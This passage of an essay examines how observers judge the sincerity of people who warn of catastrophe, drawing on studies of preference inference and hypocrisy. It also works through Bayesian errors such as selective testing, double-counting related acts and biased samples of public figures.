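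Observers can also allow for weakness of will. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used a similar map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, a person takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. People who had already seen her choose the café twice gave their highest ratings to the explanation that she had yielded to temptation. Another group, who had no such history and wrote their own explanations, more often said that she liked that branch or didn't know about a nearer one.

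A critic who knows only one fact about a stranger is in the same position as the second group. He sees her full pension and concludes that she doesn't believe in the danger. Her sister, who has watched her put off every unpleasant letter for thirty years, would be more likely to think she hadn't got around to the paperwork.

In another of these experiments, people watched someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, when she took a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop. Of the 50 participants, 54 per cent concluded that she preferred the café. That is within sampling error of an even split, but counting her choices alone would have clearly favoured the doughnuts. The detour is some evidence that she preferred the café, because she would have had no reason to avoid a shop that didn't tempt her. A standing order for the engineer's donations would be the same kind of evidence.

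People also need time to find out what a new belief calls for. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. They prove that some methods of inferring her preferences are reliable under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. If the biologist spent her first month giving money to a useless charity, she may have been learning, and her later conduct deserves more weight. This conflicts with the advice to look early, before fear wears off. An observer can still use both periods to judge different things, such as how upset she was in the first month and how well she chose in the third year.

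### How people judge hypocrites

Critics who find a gap between a person's words and conduct often call him a hypocrite, and they usually mean to accuse him of more than inconsistency. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of an act falsely signals that they don't do it themselves.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes five studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a runner on a team where someone was taking drugs and a student in a class where someone had cheated on a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how he himself behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying he didn't do it.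 In the third, people thought worse of a man who downloaded files illegally while condemning the practice than of one who did it and denied it.

The fourth study bears most directly on people who warn of a catastrophe. Its characters condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who committed the act and said nothing about it. In a fifth study, admitting to an unrelated misdeed of equal seriousness didn't help.

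If these results carry over, a climate scientist who says "I fly too much, and here is why" has removed most of what people dislike about the gap between words and conduct. Bloom's professor could have admitted that he was still saving, and people would probably have thought little worse of him. But the studies measured how trustworthy and likeable people found a character in an invented story, not whether the character believed what he said. A runner who takes drugs and condemns doping may sincerely think it wrong, and people may like a speaker who is making everything up.

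Critics have motives too. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people mostly charge others with hypocrisy when they feel threatened, and that the charge helps them to reject an unwelcome message. A warning of extinction is very unwelcome, and if it comes with a demand to stop flying or close one's company, the listener has a second reason to look for conduct that seems inconsistent with the warning, such as saving for a pension. This hypothesis is about why people make the charge, so it can't show that a particular charge is false. A defender who dismisses every critic as frightened is also rejecting an unwelcome message by discrediting the person who delivers it.

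Other people's judgments can also push speakers to overstate their principles. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, of how people judge speakers who say that lying is sometimes all right. Participants penalised hypocrites who condemned all lying and then lied, but they penalised the flexible speakers more, even though those speakers described their own conduct accurately.

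The same pressure probably applies to someone asked in an interview whether violence could ever be justified to prevent extinction. "Never" is the safe answer, whatever he thinks about trolley problems. An observer should therefore give little weight to how absolute a public principle sounds.

### Mistakes the judge can make

A critic who looks at a person's conduct before choosing a test of her sincerity will nearly always find a failure. Suppose there are ten things a believer might do, and that a sincere person does each with probability 0.8 and a pretender with probability 0.6. If the critic picks one in advance and she hasn't done it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, which lowers the probability that she is sincere from 50 to 33 per cent. Suppose he instead searches all ten and reports any failure he finds. If the acts are independent, a sincere person fails at least one of them 89 per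 cent of the time and a pretender 99 per cent, so the ratio is 0.9 and the probability should fall only to 47 per cent.

The same search would provide more evidence if the critic reported all ten results. A sincere person would fail two on average and a pretender four, so seven failures would be strong evidence of pretending.

Admirers also make this mistake. They can find one sacrifice in almost anyone's life, and they overlook the many that the person could have made but didn't.

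Related acts are easy to count twice. A critic of the biologist might list her pension, her mortgage, her life insurance, her daughter's college fund and a five-year car loan. If he gives each of them the pension's ratio of 0.84, his estimate falls from even odds to 30 per cent, whereas the pension by itself would lower it only to 46 per cent. But all five come from a single decision or habit of living as if the future will be normal. Once he knows about the pension, he learns almost nothing more from the mortgage, so its ratio should be close to 1.

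The company head's table may contain the same error in his favour. Suppose the law he campaigned for would have forced him to delay his next model anyway, and he announced his support and the delay in one speech. Then the delay was bound to follow from his support under all four explanations, and it should be removed from the table. Removing it lowers the probability of strategy from 92 per cent to 81 and raises that of insincerity from just under 1 per cent to nearly 3. Each new item should be assessed by how probable it was given everything already on the list.

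The people an observer has heard of are a poor sample of those who say they expect a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people say this and 100 of them are pretending. Pretenders want attention, so suppose half of them become well known, compared with one in twenty of the sincere. The public then sees 50 pretenders and 45 sincere believers, and concludes that about half of the whole group is pretending. Among the people it never hears of, only about one in eighteen is. Someone who applies the public's impression to a quiet colleague who mentions her fears over lunch will start with much too low an estimate of the odds that she is sincere.

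Selective reporting can also make sincere people look insincere. Newspapers may cover one researcher's resignation but not the forty others who shared her fears and stayed. A reader who sees only the resignation may decide that sincere believers resign, and then treat staying as evidence that the others were insincere.

The last mistake is to demand an act that one would condemn if the person performed it. A critic tells the biologist that if she meant what she said, she would have burned down a laboratory. If she did burn one down, he would call her deranged and think her no more sincere. These reactions are inconsistent under Bayes' rule, because his current estimate of her sincerity, like the engineer's credence in doom, must be the weighted average of the estimates he may hold later. If he now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is sincere, and arson would leave that estimate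 unchanged, then her peacefulness can't lower it to 30 per cent unless he had been certain that she would commit arson.

In the biologist's table, peacefulness had a ratio of 0.999 because almost no sincere believer is violent. A critic who thinks peacefulness should count more heavily against sincerity has to claim that a good share of sincere believers would attack someone, and then explain why people who feared nuclear war so rarely did. He would do better to name something he would respect her for doing, such as turning down a grant from a laboratory she calls unsafe, and then find out whether she has had the chance.
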